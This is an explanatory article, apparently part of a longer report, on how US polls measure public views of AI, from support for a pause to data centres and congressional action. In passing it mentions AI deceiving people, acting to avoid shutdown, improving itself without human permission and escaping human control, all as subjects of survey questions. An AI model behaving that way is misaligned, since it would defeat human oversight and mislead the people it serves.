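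Republicans may have become less concerned about AI. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 66% of them thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with about half in the later AP-NORC poll. Trump called fears about AI a hoax between the two polls. But the polls were run by different organizations and asked different questions, so they can't show that opinion changed or that Trump's remark was the cause.

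Support for slowing down depends even more on the question asked. The table uses polls reported by Reason, Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*, The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Questions are paraphrased unless they are in quotation marks.

| Poll | Question | Result |
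|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | "A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development" | Almost 70% in favour |
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, September 2023, 1,118 Americans | Should regulation aim to prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or move fast and risk mistakes? | 77% get it right, 23% move fast |
| Bryson Gillette, 29 September–5 October 2025, 2,000 US adults | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | Just under two thirds in favour |
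| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 US adults | Pause development to reduce the risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |

The first and last rows can't be compared directly to show a fall in support for a pause, from almost 70% to 48%, because the questions differed. The 2023 question was about a short pause on some kinds of AI. Politico's was about more powerful AI in general, and its option to continue mentioned the large benefits that AI could bring. In all six countries where Public First asked Politico's question, between 45% and 51% chose a pause, according to irtafax.com. Axios Harris got its 77% partly because the alternative was to rush and make mistakes, which few people would choose on any subject.

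CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, so a politician could cite the poll to argue for either a slowdown or a race.

The Blaze reports that more than half of Americans believe AI could wipe out humanity. That majority includes the 26% of poll respondents who saw a moderate risk. Without them, the share falls to 37%, made up of 20% who saw a significant risk and 17% who said AI would almost certainly wipe out humanity.

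### AI that improves itself

The Bryson Gillette survey included direct questions about self-improvement. It appears on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in 2023. Respondents read a description of "Expert-level AI", which can match skilled people in many fields, and then judged a list of its risks. Fifty-nine percent said that "systems improving without human permission" was a good reason not to develop it. For "Superhuman AI", 64% said the same of systems improving "beyond human intervention".

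These answers show how people react to the idea once someone explains it, not how many had thought about it before. The survey described Superhuman AI as systems that could speed up their own improvement and might follow Expert-level AI within weeks or months. Few respondents thought Expert-level AI would lead to Superhuman AI that quickly.

People who scored higher on Bryson Gillette's quiz about AI's current abilities were more worried about AI. Among high scorers, 69% saw improvement without permission as a good reason not to develop Expert-level AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the score partly measures exposure to warnings about AI, because the quiz asked whether AI can already deceive people or act to avoid being shut down, and people who follow the warnings would do better on those questions.

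Self-rated expertise had a different effect. 46% of people who said they had advanced or expert knowledge supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who work in AI. Yet AI workers' most supported approach was heavily regulated development, so some of them must have backed both. A possible explanation is that using AI seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), a survey of 5,154 adults.

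An October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo also suggests that many people's views are unsettled. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) reports that 61% of the 1,770 adults polled thought it at least somewhat likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought the same of AI becoming too intellectually advanced to control, so at least 24% said both. Those answers don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can find two different futures "somewhat likely", but they don't suggest firm opinions.

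### Jobs, children and data centres

People have more definite views on the parts of AI they can see. Annenberg asked what effect AI would have on thirteen areas over the next ten years. In June and July, 69% of respondents expected a negative effect on privacy, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. The list didn't include self-improving AI or loss of control, so the survey can't show how worries about them compare. It also left out copyright; the closest area was the creative arts, which 43% of those surveyed in the spring expected AI to harm.

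Opinion changed most on data centres. The share of people who opposed new ones in their area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI hardly changed. Neighbours can see a data centre, unlike the research done inside it, and a council can refuse to allow one.

Whether people put jobs or loss of control first also depends on how pollsters ask. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* found that voters lean towards the economy when they have to choose between worrying about economic disruption and worrying about AI escaping human control. People can also want the government to guard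 against something without expecting it to happen. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, from February and March 2026, only 52% of 1,004 voters were very or extremely concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans.

### Too little, too much or the wrong kind

The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) argues that automated AI research is dangerous and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. The think tank wants one committee with members from both chambers. This would help with one problem from September, when proposals came from all over Congress and nobody was in charge of them. But Hindustan Times notes that earlier AI working groups and committees produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps.

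Johnson and Trump think the alarm itself is the danger because it could lead to rules that help China. John Thickstun of Cornell makes a more technical argument against alarm. Researchers have tried for years to get AI to improve AI systems, and he told the Los Angeles Times in September that this had brought minor improvements, not big creative leaps. METR's November finding weakens that argument, because many small improvements may be enough to double the pace.

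Dean Ball argued in February that policymakers should watch automated research especially closely but keep "the hysterics to a minimum". In Hyperdimensional, Ball suggests that the public may not notice AI speeding up because most people already can't keep up with it, just as someone standing by a road may not notice that one car passes at 200 miles per hour and another at 300. The public may also never see the best models, as 17 of the 25 researchers that Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for themselves.

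There is good reason not to rely on public alarm, because it tends to follow accidents and resignations, and a steady acceleration of AI progress may produce neither until late. But alarm did help in one case. Senator Josh Hawley's subcommittee began by investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and three weeks later it heard testimony about companies' plans to automate their own research.
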